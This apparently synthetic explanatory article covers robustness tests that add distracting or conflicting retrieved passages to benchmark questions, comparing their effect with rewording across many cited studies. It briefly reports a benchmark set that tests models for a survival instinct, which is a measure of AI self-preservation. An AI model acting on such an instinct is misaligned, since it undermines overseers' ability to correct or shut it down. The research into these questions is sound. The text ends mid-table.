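# Adding Distracting or Conflicting Retrieved Passages to Benchmark Questions as a Robustness Test

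## What an injection test is and what it assumes

An injection test puts the same question to a language model twice, once alone and once with extra text in the prompt, and compares the answers. The questions come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to score and rank models. The extra text resembles a passage that a search engine might return, and it either gives no evidence about the answer or contradicts it. Testers call a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a flip. They count flips to measure how easily the extra text changes a model's answers.

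Despite the similar name, an injection test differs from prompt injection, a security attack that hides commands in text the model will read. An injection test adds information but does not change the model's instructions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) makes the same distinction. One group of its tests inserts irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems, and a separate group appends orders that conflict with the task.

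### How passages get into a prompt

Benchmark questions usually reach the model with no accompanying text. A factual benchmark might ask when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the model has to answer from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. This is the closed-book condition. In everyday use, as Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Intrusion Pathway*, the question now tends to arrive with search results, the output of other software and parts of earlier conversation.

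One standard source of such text is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search system compares the user's question with a store of documents, such as a copy of Wikipedia or a company's manuals, and retrieves the few passages that seem to match best. Software adds those passages to the prompt, often above the question, and gives the whole prompt to the model to answer. For example, *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a simple prompt for multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common falsehoods. The prompt has a line introducing some documents from the web, then the documents, then the question with two options and a request to reply with a single letter.

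RAG is meant to supply facts the model lacks. When the search goes well, the prompt includes a gold passage, which is one that contains or implies the right answer. Searches also return passages that only share a topic or a few words with the question, so answering correctly also depends on how the model handles the retrieved text. Asking the question without any passages doesn't test this.

A model that answers better on clean prompts may not answer better when distracting text is added. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on eleven datasets with and without added text. On clean prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 72.0. When the prompts included misleading material tailored to each question, Gemini's average fell to 48.0 and gpt-oss-120b's to 50.2. That two-point gap is too small to show that one model is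 more robust in general, and the results differ by dataset. On MultihopRAG, whose questions draw on several documents, Gemini dropped from 84.0 to 33.0 while gpt-oss-120b dropped from 77.0 to 72.4. On SealQA, another RAG dataset, Gemini's score barely changed and gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points. The clean scores did not predict either result, which is a problem for anyone who used them to choose a model for a search product.

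### One question in four versions

| Version | Text above the question | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | When was Abraham Lincoln born? |
| Reworded | None | What is Abraham Lincoln's date of birth? |
| With an irrelevant passage | Robert Todd Lincoln, Abraham Lincoln's eldest son, was born on August 1, 1843. | When was Abraham Lincoln born? |
| With a conflicting passage | Abraham Lincoln, the sixteenth US president, was born on March 4, 1811. | When was Abraham Lincoln born? |

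The right answer in every row is February 12, 1809. Rewording changes the question's words but keeps its meaning. An irrelevant passage gives no evidence about the answer, even if it is on topic. The one in the table, adapted from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), is also a distracting passage, which means it looks relevant and tends to draw a wrong answer. It looks relevant because it mentions the right family and gives a date of birth. Much of the literature calls distracting passages hard negatives. A sentence about volcanic soil would be just as irrelevant but far less distracting. The conflicting passage explicitly states a different answer.

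Which wrong answer a model gives also matters. A model that replies "August 1, 1843" has almost certainly taken the date from the passage, whereas one that replies "1808" may have recalled the date incorrectly. The adoption rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the wrong answer that the passage suggests.

### The invariance assumption

The comparison assumes that the added text does not change the right answer, so a robust model's answer should not change either.

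This way of testing draws heavily on software engineering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that accuracy on held-out questions often overestimates how well language software performs, and proposed CheckList, a method that tests specific behaviors. One of its tools is the invariance test, which alters the input in a way that should not change the answer and then checks whether the answer changes. Golsefid's arithmetic tests apply the same rule to rewording, misspellings and irrelevant sentences, all of which should leave the answer unchanged.

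Researchers have to check that the rule applies to each item. Golsefid generated 5,673 candidate items and discarded 1,200, roughly one in five, because they failed at least one automatic check. Lee and colleagues removed 2.7% of their data with a filter meant to catch added text that helped the model. Amiraz and colleagues exclude any passage that contains the reference answer or that a second model, built to detect implication, classifies as implying it.

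The assumption fails when a passage contains real evidence, for example when it is more current than the benchmark's answer key. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) repeats an example from earlier work in which the prompt describes Elon Musk as the owner and chief executive of Twitter and asks who the chief executive is, and the model answers Jack Dorsey. If the answer key dated from Dorsey's time, an injection test would score that outdated answer as robust and penalize a model that followed the passage.

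Every conflicting passage raises a milder form of the same problem. For a model that can't look things up, a sentence saying Lincoln was born in 1811 is some evidence that he was. Lincoln is famous enough that the model should overrule the sentence, but it may do better to trust a passage about an obscure footballer. The right answer also depends on the prompt, because a model told to answer only from the passage should reply "1811". One prompt in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) resolves this by telling the model to favor well-established knowledge when it conflicts with the retrieved text. Without such an instruction, the invariance assumption is partly a guess about what the user would want.

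An added passage can also make the question ambiguous. President Abraham Lincoln's grandfather, born in 1744, was also named Abraham Lincoln. If a paragraph about the grandfather appears above the question "In what year was Abraham Lincoln born?", both 1809 and 1744 are defensible answers.

Added text can also clear up an ambiguity. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which the small model Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete with "love" or "football". When related text came first, such as a sentence naming Russian as the main language of Russia, the top completions shifted toward Spanish. The Russian sentence doesn't mention Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Kukreja and colleagues found a similar effect on the score a model gives to "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. The sentence "The capital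 of France is Paris" raised the score, and "Computers are useful" lowered it. A tester who counts only the answers that turn wrong will miss cases like these.

### Reading comprehension and robustness

An injection test is meant to measure robustness, the ability to keep a right answer despite text that should not matter. A single score can easily mix robustness with reading comprehension, the ability to find an answer in a supplied text.

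Three models could handle the prompt with the 1811 passage differently. The first interprets the passage correctly but answers 1809 from what it learned in training. The second ignores all passages and also answers 1809. The third interprets the passage correctly, relies on it, and answers 1811. The test gives the second model full marks, even though it would be useless in a RAG system, which has to take facts from retrieved text. The third model gets no marks, although it read the passage correctly.

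The passage about Lincoln's son creates a different ambiguity. A model that answers 1843 may have mistaken the son's birth year for Lincoln's, which is a failure of reading. It may have dropped a correct answer that it would have given without the passage, which is a failure of robustness. Or it may have been unable to answer correctly even without the passage, in which case there was no correct answer for the passage to change.

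A total score doesn't show any of this. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly with passages added. The first answered 72 correctly closed-book and lost two of those, so it is very steady. The second answered 95 correctly closed-book and lost 25. Its degradation rate, the share of its correct closed-book answers that became wrong when passages were added, is 25 out of 95, or 26%.

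Basmov and colleagues found the same mixture in the opposite kind of test, a reading test that counted the passage's answer as correct. They took 50 simple factual questions that ChatGPT could already answer and wrote three sets of one-sentence passages. The first set was true, the second contained false facts, and the third replaced real people and things with invented ones, such as the Zogloxians, who fought for women's rights. The models scored at or near 100% on the true passages, but this is weak evidence of reading, since ChatGPT at least already knew those answers. On the false passages, GPT-3.5 fell below 70% on F1, a score for word overlap with the reference answer, and so did GPT-4 under one of its two prompts. On the invented passages, every model was again close to perfect.

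So the models could read sentences of this kind, and the conflict with their own knowledge lowered the middle result. Invented facts isolate reading because parametric knowledge can neither help nor interfere. Isolating robustness requires separate control conditions, starting with asking the question closed-book, without any passages.

### Origins: SQuAD and GSM-IC

Two earlier experiments shaped the method. Both supplied text that contained everything the model needed, and the model had to find the right material among the wrong. The Lincoln example differs because the right date appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to keep to the answer it learned in training.

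Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph they tested from SQuAD. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a span of text from the paragraph. To write the distracting sentence, their program changed the question to be about something else, picked a fake answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement, which online workers then edited. In one example, the paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the added sentence says that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had correctly named Elway as the 38-year-old quarterback changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

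The average F1 score across sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst case, because the procedure tried up to five sentences per question on each system and kept the most harmful one. With one sentence picked at random, the average was about 47. Human readers' scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentences, which is good evidence that the sentences did not change the right answers. Jia and Liang also required that no added sentence contradict the correct answer. They inspected 100 of one system's failures and found one violation, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and left the meaning unchanged.

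They chose to add text partly because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which made automatic rewording unreliable. Adding a distracting sentence also tests whether a model can tell apart sentences that differ in meaning, while rewording tests for the opposite fault of treating sentences with the same meaning as different.

Later systems have done better on such material, but distractors still lower their scores. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a small model from 2020. Without any training against distractors, its exact-match score fell from 85.5% on ordinary SQuAD questions to 68.9% on Jia and Liang's version. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), the much larger GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points on questions that need several steps of reasoning when the prompt included four plausible distracting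 paragraphs.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to arithmetic with a dataset called GSM-IC. The team took 100 school word problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence is that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24. Templates varied the sentence's topic, names and size of numbers to produce 58,052 variants, and the team checked by hand that the additions did not change the solutions.

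OpenAI's code-davinci-002, with a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 variants. It solved every sampled variant for only 6 of the 100 problems, and the best of the basic prompting methods did so for 18. This standard is strict because the sample has about forty variants of each problem and one wrong answer is enough to fail.

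The original GSM-IC sentences no longer reduce strong models' accuracy much, though new ones can. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the hardest kinds of GSM-IC distractor and found that accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. They then wrote new distractors, placing statements about probability between "You have an apple and an orange" and a request to count the fruit. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from scratch to control exactly which distractors went in, and also found models sensitive to them. *DAGGER* (2026) found that distractors in Bangla word problems lowered accuracy by 14 to 20 points, even for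 models trained to reason at length. Models also differ widely. When Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to problems from the same family as GSM-IC, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within two points of their normal accuracy, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, while GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%.

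## Whether added passages lower accuracy more than rewording does

A common claim is that added text lowers a model's accuracy more than rewording the question does. This is plausible because a distracting passage supplies a wrong answer that the model can copy, while a reworded question asks for the same thing and adds no new facts. Whether the claim is true matters to anyone who can run only one kind of robustness test.

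Accuracy fell more with added text than with rewording in two published studies, but the studies used different questions, prompts and models, so they don't show which change would lower accuracy more on the same questions. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers a wide range of academic subjects, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points across 23 models. When Lee and colleagues added distracting text to MultihopRAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 51 points.

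### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests added passages and rewording on the same questions, with the same models, instructions and scoring. Accuracy can fall further on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, because a model that guesses among four options is still right a quarter of the time, and a passage that suggests a wrong answer may do little harm if that answer isn't among the options.

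The comparison also needs evidence that the right answer stayed the same. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, had GPT-4-Turbo modify benchmark questions and then asked 30 people to review 1,800 of the results. The reviewers judged 94% of these equivalent to the originals and the listed answer still correct for 97%. If the listed answer is wrong for the other 3%, a model that answers every question correctly would score only 97%. Rewriting can also remove information. One original question quotes Edward Gibbon on religion in the Roman world and asks for his interpretation, but the modified version leaves out the quotation.

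Researchers often use another language model for this check, but it can accept edits that change the meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes 68 kinds of small edits to a text. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the edits kept the meaning. The model accepted every layout edit and 74% of edits to individual words. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

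Rewording a question in a RAG system can change which passages the search finds, so testers have to hold the passages fixed to measure the effect of rewording alone. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) separated the effect on search from the effect on answering in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They took questions such as "when does the cannes film festival take place" and made them more formal, vaguer or wordier, or added typing errors. Three small models then answered each version without passages (closed-book), with gold passages only, and with the passages a real search returned.

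Typing errors lowered accuracy a lot when the models answered without any passages, but the models mostly recovered when they were given the gold passages, which contain the answer. With real searches on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, accuracy largely followed how well the search system handled the new wording. So some of the drop in accuracy from rewording a question can come from irrelevant passages that the new wording retrieves. A tester who reruns the search after rewording can't separate the effect of those passages from the effect of the wording itself.

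Comparing added passages with rewording also requires measuring the drop in accuracy the same way. A fall from 40% to 30% can be reported as 10 percentage points or as a quarter of the original score, and papers do both. Some papers average over several edits, while others report only the most harmful one.

### How much rewording lowers accuracy

Estimates of how much rewording lowers accuracy range from almost nothing to about ten points, and some of the largest come from edits that may have changed the questions' meaning. Kostić and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to reword MMLU questions. Substituting synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, while changing sentence structure, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, lowered it by only 1.6. The synonym edits also applied to the answer options, and Kostić and colleagues report no check that the edits preserved the meaning. In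 a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Maslow's theory is called the hierarchy of needs, so the model has to recognize it under an invented name.

Their results on SQuAD suggest that this matters. For that test, the team told the editing model to keep the answer's exact words in the paragraph. Replacing other words with synonyms then lowered F1 by 3.4 points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 2.7, a much smaller gap than on MMLU.

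Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded about 600 school science questions from ARC but left the answer options unchanged. Two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered questions that the other had reworded, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Automatic checks rejected rewordings that were empty, identical to the original or too short, but they could not detect changes in meaning. Navarro Carranza inspected some rewordings by hand and found cases where information had been added or dropped. The drop therefore reflects both the models' sensitivity to wording and changes in the content of some questions.

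A much larger test had a similar result. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. They kept the answer options in their original order and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Six of the models had scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, about what guessing gives, and their scores were nearly identical. They may have picked the same option every time. A model that does this has no accuracy to lose, so a small drop in its score doesn't measure its robustness.

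The same problem affects Kostić and colleagues' surprising finding that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Their smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, started at 13.3% and another, Llama 3.2 1B, at 25.7%, so neither could fall much further. On SQuAD and a set of clinical questions, larger models tended to lose less.

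*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, reports the smallest drops. GPT-4o reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways, by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewriting freely. Even with the most harmful of the three for each model and benchmark, seven of the eight models lost 1.2 points or less on average. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7.

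Romanou and colleagues also checked their edits more thoroughly than most. A model judged 100 examples of each kind of edit on each benchmark, and three experts labeled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typing errors. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The team warns, however, that rewording by a language model may make questions easier by standardizing their language, so human rewording could lower accuracy more.

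These results suggest that rewording that keeps the meaning lowers most models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by only a point or two. Typing errors, missing words and odd spacing lower it more. In the same *Brittlebench* tests, the most harmful edit of this kind lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. Counting such edits as rewording therefore gives a much larger estimate of the effect of rewording.

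Some of the drop may also occur because models saw the original questions in training. Familiar wording can help a model recall a memorized answer, and rewording removes that help. To test this, Zhu and colleagues collected 30 new reasoning questions that no model could have memorized. GPT-4 scored 60% on both the original and modified versions. This result fits the explanation, but 30 questions are too few to rule out a drop of several points.

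The studies disagree about how much rewording changes the ranking of models. On MMLU, the order of Kostić and colleagues' models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 after the synonym edits and 0.99 after the structural ones, where 1 means an identical order. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the order of six models in 63% of cases. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 63% counts every change of order, however small, and covers typing errors and stray punctuation as well as rewording. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the order most.

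Average accuracy can also hide many of the changes that rewording causes. One of Tran's edits swaps words that people commonly confuse. On ARC questions, it changed about fifty of each model's answers but left accuracy almost the same, because it corrected nearly as many answers as it made wrong.

### How much added text lowers accuracy

The broadest evidence on added text comes from NoisyBench, the benchmark behind Lee and colleagues' results. Of its eleven datasets, three test RAG, three test reasoning, three test what the team calls alignment, such as social bias, and two test the use of software tools in simulated customer service. Each model attempts 2,766 examples in four settings:

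- the question alone
- the question with a randomly chosen document
- the question with a randomly chosen conversation between a user and a chatbot
- the question with distracting text that a language model wrote for that question

The random documents come from an existing long-text benchmark, and the random conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats. On MultihopRAG, adding a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by three points and adding a random conversation lowered it by one, while adding distracting text that looked relevant lowered it by 51. Almost all of the 51-point drop therefore came from what the distracting text was about.

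That pattern does not hold everywhere. On the same dataset, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70 to 41 with a random document, but only to 63 with distracting text. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell slightly more with a random document than with distracting text. These exceptions make the effect on one dataset an unreliable predictor of the effect on another.

Lee and colleagues report falls of "up to 80%", and this headline depends heavily on how they averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

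harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean of 50 and 1 is 25.5, but their harmonic mean is just under 2.

The 80% drop is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The drop is this large mainly because of the retail customer-service tasks, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That 0.8 accounts for more than 70% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate the lower mean. Without the retail tasks, the harmonic mean would have fallen by 51%. The arithmetic mean across all eleven datasets fell by 45%.

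The table gives means for four of the seven models, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show the drop from the clean score to the score with distracting text, as a percentage of the clean score.

| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random conversation | Distracting text | Fall, arithmetic mean | Fall, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 29% | 38% |
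| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 21% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 45% | 81% |

The small model also looks less unusual when the drop is measured in points. It lost about 22, slightly fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 23, but its percentage drop is larger because it started from a lower score. Across all seven models, the drops are still large, at 16 to 23 points with distracting text and 6 to 14 with a random document. The previous section's averages for Gemini and gpt-oss-120b were also harmonic means, but the arithmetic means rank the two models the same way, both on clean prompts and with distracting text.

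Lee and colleagues mistakenly attribute steep falls on BBQ, a test of social bias, to random text. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, but their results table lists both low scores under distracting text. With random text, neither model scored below 84. Random text did sharply lower scores on other alignment questions. On a set that tests for a survival instinct, a random conversation lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7, while distracting text lowered it only to 82.5.

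The loss of accuracy also depends on the software around the model. When Lee and colleagues let models call tools such as a search system and a calculator, scores rose on clean prompts. With any of the three kinds of added text, the same setup did worse than the model on its own. The team attributes this to models relying too heavily on the tools' output and carrying early mistakes into later steps.

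### Studies that made both kinds of change

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample to the claim that added passages lower accuracy more than rewording does. They made both changes to the same questions and tested the same models. They used GPT-4-Turbo to add context that was on topic but did not help answer the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and ARC), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

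| Benchmark | Change | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Rewording | −6.0 | −3.4 | −2.8 |
| MMLU | Added context | −2.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ARC | Rewording | −2.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| ARC | Added context | −1.9 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | Rewording | −4.4 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| GSM8K | Added context | −3.6 | −3.6 | −0.5 |
| BBH | Rewording | +1.1 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
| BBH | Added context | +0.9 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

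On MMLU, rewording lowered all three models' accuracy by two to three points more than added context did. The differences on ARC are too small to mean much, since scores typically varied by about a point when Zhu and colleagues repeated their main experiment. On arithmetic and reasoning, added context lowered the two weaker models' accuracy more than rewording did, most clearly on BBH.

The added context in this experiment was mild. One arithmetic problem asks how much Janet earns by selling the duck eggs left over after breakfast and baking. A modified version, which also rewords the problem, describes a small farm, a hearty breakfast and a bustling market. None of those details suggests a different total. So the experiment shows that rewording can lower accuracy more than mild background does, but it doesn't test distracting passages. The results also call for caution because a review found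 that the listed answer was no longer correct for about 3% of the modified questions, which is roughly as large as GPT-4-Turbo's loss from added context on MMLU.

*Brittlebench* allows a similar comparison with newer models. Romanou and colleagues reworded questions and also added framing text, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation of the task. The framing text contained no competing answer. The most harmful framing lowered accuracy more than the most harmful rewording for six of the eight models, but often by less than a point. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.6 points with framing and 0.4 with rewording, while GPT-5 lost 4.8 with framing and 5.7 with rewording. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14.8 points with framing and none with rewording. None of the three Qwen models lost more than 1.2 points from either.

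In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing retrieved passages. They wrote questions about financial filings, economic surveys and housing programs, then tested nine models on 6,000 of them. In one condition they changed the question and supplied the gold passage, and in another they kept the question and changed the passage. All nine models got lower robustness scores when the passage changed. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 0.645 with changed questions and 0.438 with changed passages.

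Zeng and colleagues conclude that models are weakest at handling changed documents, but the scores don't measure how much each change lowers accuracy. One passage change deletes the answer from the gold passage. A model that doesn't already know the answer can't find it there, so the scoring gives credit for declining to answer. A model can therefore score low because it guessed instead of saying it didn't know, even if the passage didn't mislead it. Another passage change rewords the text by translating it into a different language and back, and one question change adds irrelevant information, so the passage changes and the question changes both mix rewording with other changes. The published scores also omit a result for the original question with its original passage, so readers can't calculate how far accuracy fell.

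*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) reports the largest effect of irrelevant text. The researchers added Wikipedia pages, financial reports and news articles to GSM8K problems, filling up to 90% of each model's context window. Accuracy fell by an average of 56 points across ten models. Adding a few related details instead, such as describing a woman who makes omelets as a fitness enthusiast, lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points across thirteen models.

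Much of the 56-point fall is due to length. With the long documents, models failed to give any answer about 30% of the time, often because they got stuck repeating themselves, and Llama-3.1-8B never answered. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points with the long documents and none with the related details. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, lost only 3.6 points in each condition.

This experiment can't settle the claim either, because it has no rewording condition. Chatziveroglou and colleagues drew a new sample of 56 problems for each experiment, so each problem is worth 1.8 points and some of the differences may be due to chance. Each tested model also wrote its own related details, so different models were tested on different versions of the problems.

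### Where the claim holds

No study here makes a fully fair comparison between rewording questions and adding passages that suggest a wrong answer. A rough comparison is possible because both the synonym tests and NoisyBench included gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The next table shows how many points each model lost. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while MuSiQue and MultihopRAG have questions that each require several facts.

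| Change | Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | MMLU | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| New sentence structure | MMLU | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Random document | GPQA | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Random conversation | GPQA | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| Distracting text | GPQA | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Distracting text | MuSiQue | 20.7 | 36.5 |
| Distracting text | MultihopRAG | 4.6 | 46.0 |

On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy losses from added text and from synonyms overlap. Distracting text lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GPQA about half as much as synonyms lowered it on MMLU. The evidence that added text does more harm than rewording looks much stronger for open questions that combine several facts. On those questions, three of the four losses from distracting text are at least twice as large as either model's loss from synonyms. The exception is gpt-oss-120b on MultihopRAG, where it lost less than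 five points.

There is good evidence that distracting passages lower accuracy more than rewording does on the kinds of questions a RAG system handles, though not for every model. The evidence is weaker for random documents. They usually lower accuracy more than careful rewording does, but their average drop of 6 to 14 points overlaps with the drops from synonym edits and typing errors. Harmless background detail often does not lower accuracy more than rewording does on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

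Weaker models are more likely to lose accuracy even when the added text suggests no wrong answer. Personas and emotional appeals lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, and background details in reasoning problems lowered GPT-3.5's. Stronger models tend to handle such text better, but they can still lose accuracy when given distracting passages. In NoisyBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on clean prompts and one of the smallest losses from random documents, yet it lost more points to distracting text than any other model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone choosing between added passages and rewording to test a newer model should first try both on a sample of the same questions.

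## Why models are misled by passages they should ignore

A passage can lower accuracy in several ways, and each produces different evidence in an injection test. The model may copy a wrong word from the passage. It may become less likely to give the right answer even when the passage contains no rival answer. On problems that take several steps, it may use an irrelevant fact in one of the steps. Some errors occur simply because the prompt included an instruction to rely on the passages.

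### Copying words from the passage

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token t = e^(logit of t) / (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

If a passage adds x to one token's logit, the odds of that token against any token with an unchanged logit grow by a factor of e^x. Adding 1 makes the odds 2.7 times as high, and adding 2.3 makes them ten times as high.

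In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues found that a token becomes more likely to come next simply because it has already appeared in the prompt. They call this contextual entrainment. One of their prompts asks what color mangoes are on the inside. They put a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or the random word "Promotion" before it. The added text raised the probability of words like "white", "Ottawa" and "Promotion" in all the models they tested, which were GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply it by 10 to 100.

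Copying alone will often leave the answer unchanged, because even a hundredfold rise takes a probability of 0.1% only to 10%. On questions about capital cities, a wrong capital named in the added text rose from an average rank of 1,757 among Llama-3.1-8B's candidate tokens to about 38, but the right capital still ranked first. Copying is more likely to change the answer when the right answer has only a small lead.

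False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was where Greece is, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score for "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score for "Asia", although neither statement mentions Greece.

Niu and colleagues traced the copying to particular attention heads. An attention head is a small component that, at each position in the text, weights every earlier position and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, 36 of the 1,024 heads produced most of the copying on questions about capitals. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model ranked Moscow fourth as the capital of Nigeria. With the 36 heads switched off, Moscow dropped to 68th, and the model did nearly as well as before on other tasks. Each kind of fact involved a different set of 30 to 110 heads.

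If copying is the cause, the wrong answers in an injection test should be words from the passage, so the adoption rate should be high. Models should sometimes copy even from passages on unrelated topics. On multiple-choice questions, a passage that names one of the wrong options should cause more errors than one that names none.

Copying also changes with model size. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it in two families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The larger models resisted false claims better but copied meaningless words more. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, but by only 2.30 in the largest. A random word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest.

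If that trend continued, today's largest models would handle false claims well and lose accuracy mainly to random text. The NoisyBench results of Lee and colleagues give little support for this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro lost far more points to distracting text than to random documents. However, the scaling study tracked the score of a single token in models not trained to follow instructions, while NoisyBench scored the final answers of models trained to reason. The scaling trend therefore doesn't reliably predict how a current model will do in an injection test.

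Copying also cannot explain every changed answer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed invented words before benchmark questions. Each word was made of three to eight random letters, so the text contained no plausible answer to copy. With about 10,000 tokens of this text, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This figure is corrected for chance variation. Even ten tokens changed some answers.

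### Weaker support for the right answer

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues asked why irrelevant text lowers the score of the right answer itself. The sentence "Computers are useful" lowered both the probability and the logit of "Berlin" as Germany's capital. If the sentence had only made "computers" more likely, Berlin's probability would still have fallen, because probabilities have to add up to one, but its logit would have stayed the same.

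The table shows how it changed with different sentences before "The capital of Germany is". The last column gives each change as odds, using the formula above.

| Added text | Kind of text | Change in Berlin's logit | Odds of "Berlin" against an unaffected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Gold | +4.8 | about 120 times as high |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Irrelevant, same topic | +1.8 | 6 times as high |
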